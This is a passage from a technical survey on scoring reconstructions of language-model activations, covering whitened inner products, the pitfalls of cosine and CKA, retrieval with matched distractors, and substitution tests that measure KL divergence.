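with the covariance itself in the middle instead of its inverse. The corresponding error, δᵀCov(γ)δ, has a simple meaning. It is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the changes that δ makes to the token scores. An error that raised every score by the same amount would leave the probabilities alone, and it gets a weight of zero. This holds only for the activation that the model multiplies with the unembeddings; at earlier layers, weights based on the model's output have to take the remaining layers into account.

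The two arguments for reweighting therefore conflict. Acharya and colleagues found concept vectors in directions where the unembeddings vary little. Whitening with the unembedding covariance would give those directions a large weight, but the causal inner product for activations gives them a small one.

It is also unclear how much evidence the right angles provide. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which critiques both this paper and a follow-up on hierarchies of concepts, reports that the right angles in the follow-up's results appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. Replying to a related post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, the follow-up's team agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and added several. In one of them, replacing a concept's parent category with a random one gave nonzero cosines. Baselines are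 particularly important here because unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles anyway in a whitened space with thousands of dimensions.

### Low variance is not importance

A direction may have low variance because it carries a rare or subtle concept, or because the model doesn't use it. The covariance matrix can't distinguish these cases. Sarawatula and Klindt suspect that some of the directions their method amplified were noise, and that their autoencoders devoted capacity to them.

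High variance does not show how important a direction is, either. The PC1 that Delisle and Tan studied in Qwen-2.5-7B held little information about the text, but the model could not predict well without it.

Acharya and colleagues originally set out to show that the causal geometry was useful. They tried to turn a concept's vector in one language into its vector in another by whitening it, rotating it and undoing the whitening. As a control, they replaced the true principal directions with random ones but kept the same variances. If the true directions mattered, the control should have done worse.

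It did not. Over 68 combinations of model and language pair, the true directions beat a method without whitening 50.3% of the time, and the random directions beat it 51.0% of the time (p = 0.95 for the difference). Both versions improved the cosine with the correct vector by only about 0.001 on average, and the paper attributes any benefit of whitening to a general damping of high-variance directions. Whitening might still help with scoring reconstructions, which is a different task from translating concept vectors, but this test removes one reason to expect that it would.

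### Why behaviour does not fix the inner product

Two models can make identical predictions and have different cosines between their internal vectors, so a model's behaviour does not determine the right inner product.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that rescaling coordinates can change cosines without changing predictions in recommender systems that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. If we triple the first coordinate of every item and divide the first coordinate of every user by three, all the predictions stay the same. But the two items are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8.

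The training objective determines whether this freedom exists. When the penalty on large values applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, any such rescaling gives an equally good solution. In one case, Steck and colleagues could choose a rescaling that made the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. When the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't change cosines. Steck and colleagues note that even these unique cosines may not be the best measure of similarity in meaning.

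Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the training, not the cosine. If training keeps every vector at length 1, coordinates can no longer be rescaled freely, because doing so would generally change the vectors' lengths. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected their directions. NLAs normalise after training. Their developers rescale activations to length 1, but the language model that produced those activations had no such constraint.

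*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) extends the argument to activations inside a network. If we multiply a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, the output stays the same. When Cain did this in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosines between activations changed by 0.13 on average and the sets of ten nearest neighbours overlapped by only 72%. A small image network gave a similar overlap.

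Cain tested no transformers, and the argument is much weaker for them. In Llama and Qwen models, RMSNorm comes before each block's weights, and stretching one coordinate changes the length that RMSNorm divides by. The size of that change differs between activations, so no fixed adjustment to the next weights can compensate. The next weights can undo a rotation, because it keeps all lengths the same. Rotations also preserve cosines, so the cosine between two residual-stream activations does not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates in the way that Steck and colleagues describe.

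Where we read the activation matters, though. RMSNorm ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned constant. We could triple one of these constants and divide the matching weights in the next layer by three without changing the model's behaviour, so cosines between activations read just after RMSNorm are as arbitrary as those in a recommender system. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make the same distinction for attention. A head compares query vectors with key vectors, so we can transform the queries and compensate in the keys without changing the model's behaviour. This makes cosines among queries or among keys arbitrary but doesn't affect those in the residual stream.

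Full whitening avoids the problem wherever one reads the activation. If we multiply all activations by an invertible matrix, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ stays the same because the covariance Σ changes to compensate. This is an advantage, but it holds exactly only if ε is zero and nobody rescales the activations to length 1 afterwards. Adding εI to Σ makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates again.

*What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026) proves a related result about unembeddings. Adding the same vector to every unembedding changes all the token scores by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same, but the cosines can change completely. An earlier version, *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026), gives an example with the unembeddings (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), whose cosine is 0.8. Subtracting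 0.75 from each coordinate gives (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), whose cosine is −1. For any two different unembeddings, some shift makes the cosine 1 and another makes it −1.

Centring the unembeddings removes this freedom, but their cosines are still not a guide to probabilities. In one of Nielsen's centred examples, two labels with a cosine of 0.8 can never tie for the highest probability, while two with a cosine of about −0.6 can. Nielsen and Grivas show that the possible rankings of a language model's labels depend on the cosines between differences of unembeddings.

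The proof doesn't apply directly to cosines between activations because, as Nielsen points out, adding a vector to every activation does change the probabilities. But it matters for anyone who derives M from the unembeddings. The covariance in the causal inner product subtracts the mean, so adding the same vector to every unembedding doesn't change it. Acharya and colleagues did not subtract the mean, so their high-variance directions, probably the top one most of all, depend partly on an offset that has no effect on the model's predictions.

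These results narrow the choice of inner product but don't determine it. In the residual stream of a Llama or Qwen model, rotations that leave the model's behaviour unchanged don't change either the plain cosine or the fully whitened one, yet the two can rank the same pair of explanations differently.

### The closest thing to a whitened score for explanations

No published work on activation explanations appears to use a fully whitened score. The FVE, the centred cosine and Dingeto's floor-normalised score all use the identity matrix for M.

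Lek and colleagues come closest to whitening with Flow-NLA, which replaces the usual reconstruction task with a denoising task. They standardise an activation's coordinates, add random noise, and have the reconstructor use the explanation to predict the noise. The verbalizer's reward rises with how much its explanation helps, over a wide range of noise levels. Standardising falls short of whitening because the coordinates stay correlated.

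Flow-NLA's explanations contained fewer unsupported claims than the ordinary method's and were about as useful for answering questions. In Gemma-3-12B, for instance, the source text contradicted or did not support 61% of the claims, compared with 78% for the ordinary method. Standardising may have contributed to this improvement, but Lek and colleagues changed the whole training objective at once, so the result cannot show how much.

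The denoising reward addresses a weakness that no choice of M can fix. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four possibilities, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four. The explanation therefore changes neither the best single guess nor the average error, whatever weights M contains. The denoising reward gives credit for this explanation because a noisy copy of the activation is often enough to tell left from right once up and down are excluded.

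Flow-NLA's reward approximates the likelihood of the true activation given the explanation. In principle, using a likelihood removes the need to choose M. Stretching or mixing the coordinates multiplies an activation's probability density by the same factor for every explanation, so it doesn't change how explanations compare. Flow-NLA achieves this only approximately, because it covers a limited range of noise levels and adds equal noise to every standardised coordinate.

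## Comparing whole sets of activations: CKA and retrieval

Cosine similarity and the FVE compare each activation with its own reconstruction. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole set of activations with the whole set of reconstructions, by measuring whether similar activations have similar reconstructions. Retrieval measures whether a reconstruction is closer to its own activation than to other activations. CKA can be perfect even when every reconstruction is wrong, so it can't replace the cosine. Retrieval is more useful, but its difficulty depends heavily on the other activations in the comparison.

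### How to compute linear CKA

Put n activations in a matrix X, one per row, and their reconstructions in a matrix Y, in the same order.

1. Centre both matrices by subtracting from each column its average over the n rows.
2. Form the similarity matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of centred activations i and j, and Lᵢⱼ is the dot product of their centred reconstructions.
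3. Multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of L, add up the products and normalise:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes the last step as reshaping the two matrices into vectors and taking their dot product. CKA is therefore also a cosine, but between two lists of similarities, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, taking the idea from a neuroscience method called representational similarity analysis (RSA). A neuron in one brain has no known counterpart in another, so neuroscientists record both brains' responses to the same set of stimuli. For each brain, they build a matrix of the similarities between its responses to different stimuli, then compare the two matrices. They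 usually do this by flattening the matrices and correlating them, as described in *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026). RSA often uses correlations or cosines to measure the similarities in these matrices, while CKA uses dot products.

CKA cannot measure how faithful a single explanation is. Centring reduces a single activation to zero, which leaves nothing to compare. With two activations, CKA is always 1 as long as the two reconstructions differ from each other, however bad they are. In a set of thousands, one false explanation hardly changes the score.

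### A perfect score for wrong reconstructions

CKA depends only on the similarities within each set. It stays the same if we add one vector to every reconstruction, multiply all of them by the same number, or rotate or reflect them all in the same way. *POUR* (2025) gives the short proof for rotations and reflections. If R is the matrix of such a transformation, then RRᵀ is the identity, so

(XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

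and the similarity matrix does not change.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation encodes whether a text is about law or cooking, and the second encodes whether its speaker is honest or deceptive. A reconstructor gets the topic right but always reverses the honesty coordinate.

| Activation | Reconstruction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.6 |
| (2, −1) | (2, 1) | 0.6 |
| (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) | 0.6 |
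| (−2, −1) | (−2, 1) | 0.6 |

The FVE is only 0.2, but CKA is 1. For example, the dot product of the first two activations is 3, and so is the dot product of their reconstructions. If a reconstructor flipped the sign of every coordinate, each reconstruction would have a cosine of −1 with its activation but CKA would still be 1, so CKA can't be the only measure of fidelity.

Kornblith and colleagues considered it an advantage that CKA ignores rotations, because two networks trained from different random starting points can learn the same features in different neurons. They compared ten image classifiers with the same architecture, looking for the layer in one network most similar to each layer in another. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for variants of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method. CKA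 did not have this advantage in transformers, where the other measures also found corresponding layers fairly well. When comparing an activation with its reconstruction, however, a rotation is an error, because the two already share the same coordinates.

Stretching one direction more than the others changes CKA. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because they proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many dimensions as examples. Whitening the activations and the reconstructions separately before computing CKA gives such a measure, a form of CCA. Qwen2.5-7B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so with fewer examples than that, the whitened measure would normally be 1 for any reconstructions.

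### High-variance directions dominate even more

FVE weights each principal component by its variance, whereas CKA weights it roughly by the square of its variance. Kornblith and colleagues' formula for CKA shows this, and *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) confirms it by perturbing one component at a time.

Squaring makes a big difference even when no direction is very dominant. Suppose PC1 holds 10% of the variance and 1,000 other directions share the remaining 90% equally. If the reconstructions are right along PC1 and stay at the mean in every other direction, the FVE is 0.10 but CKA is 0.96.

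A 10% share is not extreme. In the layer-transfer replication, the plotted principal components held 9% of the variance at layer 20 and 45% at layer 5. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two components explain 50–90% of the variance there.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much information a representation can lose before CKA detects it. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. Their threshold for detection was the CKA difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. The difference between the original and reduced activations reached this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a sentiment classifier trained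 on the activations had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%).

Orthogonal Procrustes distance reached its threshold earlier, at about 85% of the components, when accuracy was still 70%. This measure is the distance that remains between two sets of vectors after one is rotated or reflected to bring it as close as possible to the other.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares a language model's activations before and after changes to its input, and removes the five coordinates with the highest variance before computing CKA. Anyone who removes such coordinates when scoring explanations should report CKA with and without them, because they may hold real content.

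### Outliers

A single activation can also determine CKA. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took two identical sets of vectors and moved one vector in one of the sets steadily further away. By their formula, if that vector is a typical one among 10,000 and the variance is spread over about 100 dimensions, CKA approaches about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 vectors are the same in both sets.

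They also moved whole groups of vectors in an image classifier without changing which side of the classifier's boundaries the vectors were on. CKA fell quickly towards 0, while the same linear classifier still classified over 90% of the images correctly. In another experiment, they retrained a network to produce chosen CKA values between its layers. They made the grid of values look like a Christmas tree, and accuracy dropped only from 85.9% to 85.5%. A reconstructor trained to maximise CKA might raise it in similar ways.

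*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports the same weakness with 2% of the points disturbed. As the disturbance grew, CKA and two nearest-neighbour scores dropped to near zero. The paper proposes using only the order of the similarities, which limits the damage to an amount set by the proportion of outliers.

NLA developers usually rescale activations to length 1, so one badly reconstructed activation among thousands has little effect, although a larger group can still matter.

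### Too few activations

With few activations and many coordinates, CKA can be close to 1 for unrelated data. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for random matrices. If both sets have n vectors with d independent coordinates, it reduces to

CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

For vectors with 3,584 coordinates, the size of a Qwen2.5-7B activation, this gives the following values.

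| Number of vectors | Expected CKA between unrelated random sets |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 |

Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which reduces the bias, but a CKA of 0.8 computed from a few hundred activations may still mean very little.

The bias arises because every vector is very similar to itself, so both similarity matrices have large diagonal entries even when nothing else matches. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonals and adjusts for centring. Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with recordings of people's brain activity. When they paired the recordings with the wrong images, ordinary CKA barely dropped, but debiased CKA fell to zero.

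Debiased CKA is therefore the version to use, together with a shuffled baseline. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports a debiased CKA of at most 0.0005 after shuffling 25,000 samples. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects ordinary CKA by comparing it with the values from many random shuffles, and gets nearly the same result as debiasing.

Debiased CKA estimates still vary randomly. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models became stable at about 10,000 images.

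Debiased CKA is too low when a study records only some of the neurons, even if the two populations match perfectly, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) traces this error to comparing a neuron with itself, and the error from sampling inputs to comparing an input with itself. Neuroscientists have to deal with both errors. Language model activations include all their coordinates, so only the input error matters for them, unless someone keeps a random subset of coordinates to save memory.

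### Does text length favour CKA over cosine?

Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, recommend CKA over cosine similarity, but for a different task, that of testing whether a model represents two texts of different lengths similarly. Researchers often test this by averaging each text's activations over all its tokens and taking the cosine of the two averages.

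Averaging cancels what differs between tokens and keeps what they share. For unrelated texts with m and n tokens, Mitra and Kumar derive

cos ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

where ρ is the average squared distance of an activation from the mean, divided by the squared length of the mean. With ρ = 41, the value in their test on random vectors, two unrelated texts have a cosine of 0.20 if each has 10 tokens, 0.71 with 100 tokens and 0.96 with 1,000.

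They then examined the claim that code models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way, using 164 problems solved in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. In four models, the difference in program length explained 52–75% of the variation in how close the other languages seemed to Python. When they replaced the cosine of averages with CKA on the tokens that two programs share, the variation explained in CodeLlama-7B fell from 72% to 13%, and the association with length changed sign. For English sentences and their French or German translations in Mistral-7B, length explained 23% and 33% of the variation in cosine but less than 1% of the variation in CKA.

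This is good evidence against comparing averages from texts of different lengths. The case for CKA is weaker. Mitra and Kumar report a CKA of 0.9997 for both translation pairs and take it as a sign that the languages really converge. But they required only three shared tokens per sentence pair, and the approximation above gives 0.997 for ten random vectors with 4,096 coordinates. Their printed formula also omits centring, and without it a large shared mean pushes CKA towards 1. Their explanation of the Python result isn't supported by their own formula either, because Python programs are the shortest, which should lower their cosines with other programs rather than raise them.

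An NLA's cosine usually compares one token's activation with one reconstruction, so it involves no averaging that text length could distort. But when an NLA describes averages over many tokens, as Bazzani and Mossing's does, each passage needs a shuffled baseline made from passages of the same length, because averages over longer passages are more alike. The first token may also need to be left out, because including it gave essentially any pair of words a cosine of about 1.000 in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026).

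### Where CKA is useful

CKA suits comparisons between vectors that don't share coordinates. For example, it could show whether texts with similar reconstructions from an NLA for Qwen also have similar activations in Gemma. It also suits clustering texts by their reconstructions when only the pattern of similarities needs to be right.

Debiased CKA can also help diagnose a low cosine. If CKA is high and the cosine is low, the reconstructor may be making the same error everywhere, such as reversing a feature or shifting the mean, and a fixed correction might remove it. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation or reflection that best aligns the reconstructions with the original activations. In the example with the reversed honesty feature, it would flip the second coordinate and reduce the error to zero. But a rotation in 3,584 dimensions has about 6.4 million free parameters and can overfit,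 so it should be tested on activations that weren't used to fit it. As with the mean correction in the competition mathematics experiment, the corrected score doesn't replace the uncorrected one.

### Retrieval

To test retrieval, we mix the true activation with other activations, called distractors, and rank them all by how close they are to the reconstruction. Recall@k is the fraction of reconstructions for which the true activation ranks in the top k. Random ranking would give an expected recall@k of k divided by the number of activations ranked.

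In the layer-transfer replication, Recall@10 among 500 random candidates from the same layer was above 0.40 from layer 10 to layer 25. Chance is 10/500, or 0.02, so the descriptions carried information about their own texts. At the weakest of those layers, though, more than half of the true activations may have been outside the top ten.

Retrieval has a shuffled baseline built in, because it compares each reconstruction with mismatched activations as well as the true one. A reconstructor that always outputs the mean direction can get a high cosine, but it ranks the candidates in the same order every time, so it does no better than chance. Retrieval also detects the reversed honesty feature. The reconstruction of (2, 1) is (2, −1), which is the second activation in the table, so the wrong activation ranks first. The same happens for all four activations, so Recall@1 is 0.

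But Recall@2 is 1, because the true activation always comes second. If we removed from each list the one activation that differs from the true one only in honesty, Recall@1 would also be 1. The reconstructions would be just as wrong, but the remaining distractors would all differ in topic, which the reconstructor gets right.

Retrieval scores also depend on the number of candidates. An activation that ranks above 99% of random distractors has about five ahead of it in a pool of 500 and about 500 ahead of it in a pool of 50,000. Recall@10 would be high in the small pool and near zero in the large one, so it is hard to interpret without the pool size.

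### Random and matched distractors

Retrieval against random distractors mostly tests whether an explanation conveys the topic. Two random web texts usually differ in subject, style and perhaps language, so "a recipe in French" may be enough to find the right one. In principle, nine yes-or-no distinctions can single out one activation from 500, since 2⁹ is 512, and nine is few for an explanation of several hundred tokens. Retrieval directly tests what Šekrst and Geld call identification, which doesn't require a correct description.

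Dingeto found that the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA mainly conveys the gist of a text. Paraphrasing its explanations left the reconstructions about as good as before, while masking the content words made them much worse. An NLA like that should do well at retrieval when the distractors are random.

Denamganaï compared easy and hard distractors on 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. The candidates were short written accounts of a conversation instead of activations. One method ran the explanation and each account through the reconstructor and chose the account whose vector was closest to the explanation's. Denamganaï scored each method by its gain, which is 0% if the method does no better than with shuffled evidence and 100% if it ranks the true account first every time.

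When the other accounts described different conversations, the gains for Qwen were 58–74%. When the other accounts were copies of the true one with one or two claims altered, the gain fell to about 18% for Qwen and at most 28% for Gemma. After Denamganaï paraphrased the true account so that exact wording could no longer help, the methods that use the reconstructor showed no significant gain. A language model that read the explanations and judged the accounts still showed a small gain, 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same judge reached 92–100% when it read the conversation itself.

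Denamganaï attributes the difference to training. The reward compares a reconstruction only with its target, not with close alternatives. The verbalizer also receives only the target activation, so it can't select the details that would rule out a particular alternative.

To build matched distractors from activations, we can change one fact in a text, such as a number or a name, run both versions through the model and take the activations at the same token. Lek and colleagues instead pair existing texts that have similar wording but give different answers to one question. For unit vectors, a reconstruction ĥ is closer to its own activation h than to the altered version h′ if

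ĥ · (h − h′) > 0

Everything that the two activations share cancels out, including the topic and the direction common to all activations.

Both versions in a pair need a test, because a reconstructor that gives the same vector for both would get one right and the other wrong. Its overall accuracy would be 50%, which is chance, and it would never get both versions right. The competition mathematics experiment came close to this case, because the explanations contained almost no information about the numbers.

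Random distractors work well for checking that an NLA works at a new layer or for following its progress during training. An auditor who needs to know whether an explanation conveys a particular fact should use matched distractors. If the explanation fails, the auditor should first use a probe to check that the activation contains the fact. In Dingeto's tests on web text, probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the gist, so the activations may not have contained some of the details.

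## Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Two reconstructions with the same cosine can affect a model's output very differently, depending on whether the later layers use the part of the activation that each one gets wrong. A substitution test measures the effect on the output directly by replacing the activation with the reconstruction, running the rest of the model, and comparing the new predictions with the original ones.

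### How to run a substitution test

For an activation h at one layer and one token position:

1. Run the model on the text and save its next-token probabilities at that position and all later ones.
2. Generate an explanation of h, reconstruct ĥ from it, and rescale ĥ to the length of h.
3. Run the model on the same text again, but replace h with the rescaled ĥ before the next layer.
4. Compare the new probabilities with the saved ones.

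The usual measure for step 4 is the KL divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the original probability of token v, q(v) is its probability after the substitution, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed. The other common measure is the rise in next-token prediction loss, which Delisle and Tan call the splice cost.

Loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next, so it can miss a large change in the probabilities of other tokens. Suppose the next word is "London", and the model gives it a probability of 0.2 both before and after the substitution. The probability of "Paris" falls from 0.7 to 0.1, while that of "Rome" rises from 0.1 to 0.7. The loss is 1.61 both times, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is 1.17. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*,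 prefers KL divergence for this reason. A reader replied that changes among wrong tokens may be noise that doesn't need explaining. KL divergence partly allows for this, since it gives little weight to tokens that the model originally considered unlikely.

The result also depends on how many activations are replaced. An NLA explains one activation, so the natural test replaces only that one. Later layers can still use attention to get information from the unchanged positions. Studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually replace the activations at every position at once, which leaves no unchanged positions, so their results are not comparable with those from replacing a single activation.

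### Baselines, and why zero is a bad one

A rise in loss is hard to judge without knowing how much a worthless reconstruction would cause. *SharedSAE* (2026) puts the result on a scale where 1 means that the substitution left the model's behaviour unchanged and 0 means that the reconstruction was worth no more than the mean activation:

score = (L_mean − L_recon) / (L_mean − L_original)

Each L is the loss with the named vector in place. Many SAE papers replace L_mean with the loss when the activation is set to zero. This makes the scores look better, because zeroing the residual stream erases everything the earlier layers have written. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) rejects the zero baseline because a zero vector lies outside the range of activations the model normally produces. The mean activation is closer to that range and keeps what most activations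 have in common, so it is a harder baseline to beat.

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) uses a third scale, which divides the rise in loss by the original loss. A score of 1 means no change and 0 means the loss has doubled. Suppose the loss is 3.0 originally, 3.6 with the reconstruction, 5.0 with the mean activation and 12.0 with a zero vector.

| Scale | Reconstruction | Mean activation |
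|---|---|---|
| Zero vector scores 0 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Mean activation scores 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Doubled loss scores 0 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

On the first scale, a constant vector that ignores the explanation scores 0.78. Anyone reporting such a score should also publish the raw losses, which readers can convert to other scales. A rise in loss that looks small may still be serious. For example, a rise of 0.3 is roughly the difference in loss between Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

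A test of an NLA should rescale the mean activation to the length of h, as it does the reconstruction. Otherwise only the reconstruction benefits from having the true length. The test should also include a second baseline, a shuffled reconstruction made from the explanation of a different text. This will often damage the model's output more than the mean does, because it adds specific content from the wrong text. If neither baseline changes the output much, the output hardly depends on that activation for that text, and the denominator of the score is close to zero. It is therefore safer to average the losses over many texts and calculate the score from the averages.

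### Random errors of the same size

Gurnee's experiment is the most direct evidence that vectors with the same cosine similarity to an activation can affect the model differently. It used SAEs for GPT-2 small's residual stream and ran on two million tokens of text. For each activation, Gurnee compared the SAE's reconstruction with a random vector at the same distance from the activation. A second version used a random vector with the same cosine similarity to the activation.

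The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors, depending on the layer. The two kinds of random vector gave almost the same result. Length did not explain the difference, because giving the original activation the SAE's incorrect length changed almost nothing, and correcting the reconstruction's length slightly increased the divergence.

Replacing the activations at every token might have let the SAE's errors reinforce one another from token to token, while random errors cancelled out. Gurnee therefore repeated the test, replacing the activation at only one token. The divergence was smaller for both kinds of vector, but at that token the SAE's reconstruction still caused more than twice as much divergence as the random vector.

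The gap also varied a lot between tokens. For single tokens, Gurnee drew 500 random vectors at the same distance from the original activation and found that some reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, while others did far more. Someone who relies on one explanation would not see this variation in an average over tokens.

Random error may not be a fair baseline because, as Gurnee points out, many directions may have no effect on the model's output. If 500 of 1,000 dimensions had no effect, about half of a random error's squared length would fall in them. An SAE is trained on real activations, so its errors may lie mostly in the dimensions that matter, and they would then do about twice as much damage as random errors of the same size. By the same reasoning, a ratio of 4.5 would require about 78% of the dimensions to have no effect. Another reader suggested that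 later layers filter out small disturbances spread over many features but respond to an error concentrated in a few.

*Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the activation can predict a large part of an SAE's error, so the error is far from random noise. A fairer control might be to take the error from another token's reconstruction, rescale it to the same length, and add it to h. This would keep the method's typical kind of error and remove only its connection to the activation being explained.

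No comparison of this kind seems to exist for NLAs. SAEs and NLAs make different errors, so the factor of 2.2 to 4.5 may not apply to NLAs. The control takes only one extra run of the model per activation, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### Which errors change the predictions

Let δ = h − ĥ be the error, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of each token's score with respect to each coordinate of the activation. If the error is small, replacing h with ĥ changes the scores by about −Jδ, which depends on the direction of δ as well as its size.

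The divergence is zero when there is no error and can never be negative, so it starts from a minimum and has no term proportional to δ. The first term that matters is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ × (variance of the score changes)

where the variance weights each token by its original probability. Writing the variance in matrix form gives

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀFJ and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

The matrix F is the Fisher information of the output, a standard measure of how quickly a probability distribution changes. G expresses that information at the layer being explained. Setting M = G in the weighted error δᵀMδ weights each direction by the model's sensitivity to it. *Transport Geometry as a Testable Hypothesis?* (2026) contrasts this measure with ordinary squared error, in which the directions that vary most dominate whether or not the output depends on them.

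Suppose the activation has length 1, and G is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. An error of length 0.1 gives a cosine of about 0.995 in either direction, but the divergence is about 0.5 in the first and 0.005 in the second.

The divergence also depends on how confident the model is. If only two tokens are possible, both equally likely, and an error raises one token's score by 0.2, the formula gives a divergence of 0.005. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99, the same change in scores gives about 0.0002, 25 times smaller. A reconstruction can therefore pass the test easily at a position where the next word is obvious.

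Cosine agrees with the substitution test when G is the same in every direction. With G = gI and the length restored,

KL ≈ g‖h‖²(1 − cos(h, ĥ))

so at any one position a higher cosine always means a smaller divergence. The two can also agree under a weaker condition, if the errors being compared fall on sensitive and insensitive directions in the same proportions. This is more plausible for two checkpoints of one NLA than for an NLA and an SAE. Across positions, g‖h‖² would have to stay roughly constant as well.

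Results from *Pixel Auto-Encoder* (2026) fit this. The system describes activations in pixel art and rebuilds them from the pictures. Part of its training pushes some pictures to resemble chosen images, which makes reconstruction harder. Half of the positions had no such pressure, and their mean reconstruction error was 0.214 and their mean divergence 0.242. In a group where the pressure was fairly strong, the means were 0.352 and 0.452. The divergence rose slightly faster than the error but stayed close to proportional to it. These are averages over groups of positions, so they don't show how well error predicts divergence for a single activation.

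The formula holds only for small errors, and those of today's NLAs are not small. At a cosine of 0.8, the error is 63% as long as the activation. One check is to move only halfway from h to ĥ. If the formula holds, the divergence should fall to a quarter of its full value. Otherwise, the full substitution gives the more reliable result. Where the formula holds, automatic differentiation can compute Jδ directly, without building the whole matrix G.

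A score can exclude PC1 even if the substituted vector includes it. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs without PC1, they restored the original component before the substitution. In models where PC1 dominates, these SAEs degraded the predictions up to 44% less than ordinary ones at the same sparsity. This improvement reflects both the different training and the exact PC1 component, so it does not show how sensitive the output is to PC1.

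### The worst-case bound

A different calculation gives a guarantee for errors of any size. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, apply this to the part of a network after the explained layer:

output error ≤ L × reconstruction error

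Both errors are root-mean-square averages over inputs. For a reconstruction with the correct length, the error in a single output is at most L‖h‖√(2(1 − cos)), so a higher cosine lowers this limit. Because of the square root, raising the cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 only halves it.

Kůr and colleagues checked how close real errors come to the bound in ResNet-50, an image classifier, using five ways of rebuilding activations, including an SAE. The output error was about a quarter of the bound when they rebuilt activations just before the final layer, and about a tenth when they did so one step earlier. They say the error was well below the bound because L describes the most sensitive direction, while most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that the classifier hardly used. At the earlier point, errors from different parts of the image also partly cancelled when the network averaged over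 them.

This is consistent with Gurnee's finding that SAE errors lie in unusually harmful directions, because Gurnee compares the errors with an average direction rather than the worst one. Suppose the squared effect of an average direction is a hundredth of that of the worst direction. An error that reaches a quarter of the Lipschitz bound has a sixteenth of the worst squared effect, or about six times the average.

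The bound is likely to be much looser for a language model with many layers still to run. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid L, but it is a worst case in which every layer amplifies the error as much as it can. If seven layers could each triple an error, L would be 2,187. RMSNorm also divides by the activation's length, so it is extremely sensitive when activations are very short, and no finite L exists unless the lengths stay above some minimum. The bound explains why better reconstruction should eventually preserve behaviour, but it can't establish whether a cosine of 0.9 is enough.

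### Editing an explanation and steering with it

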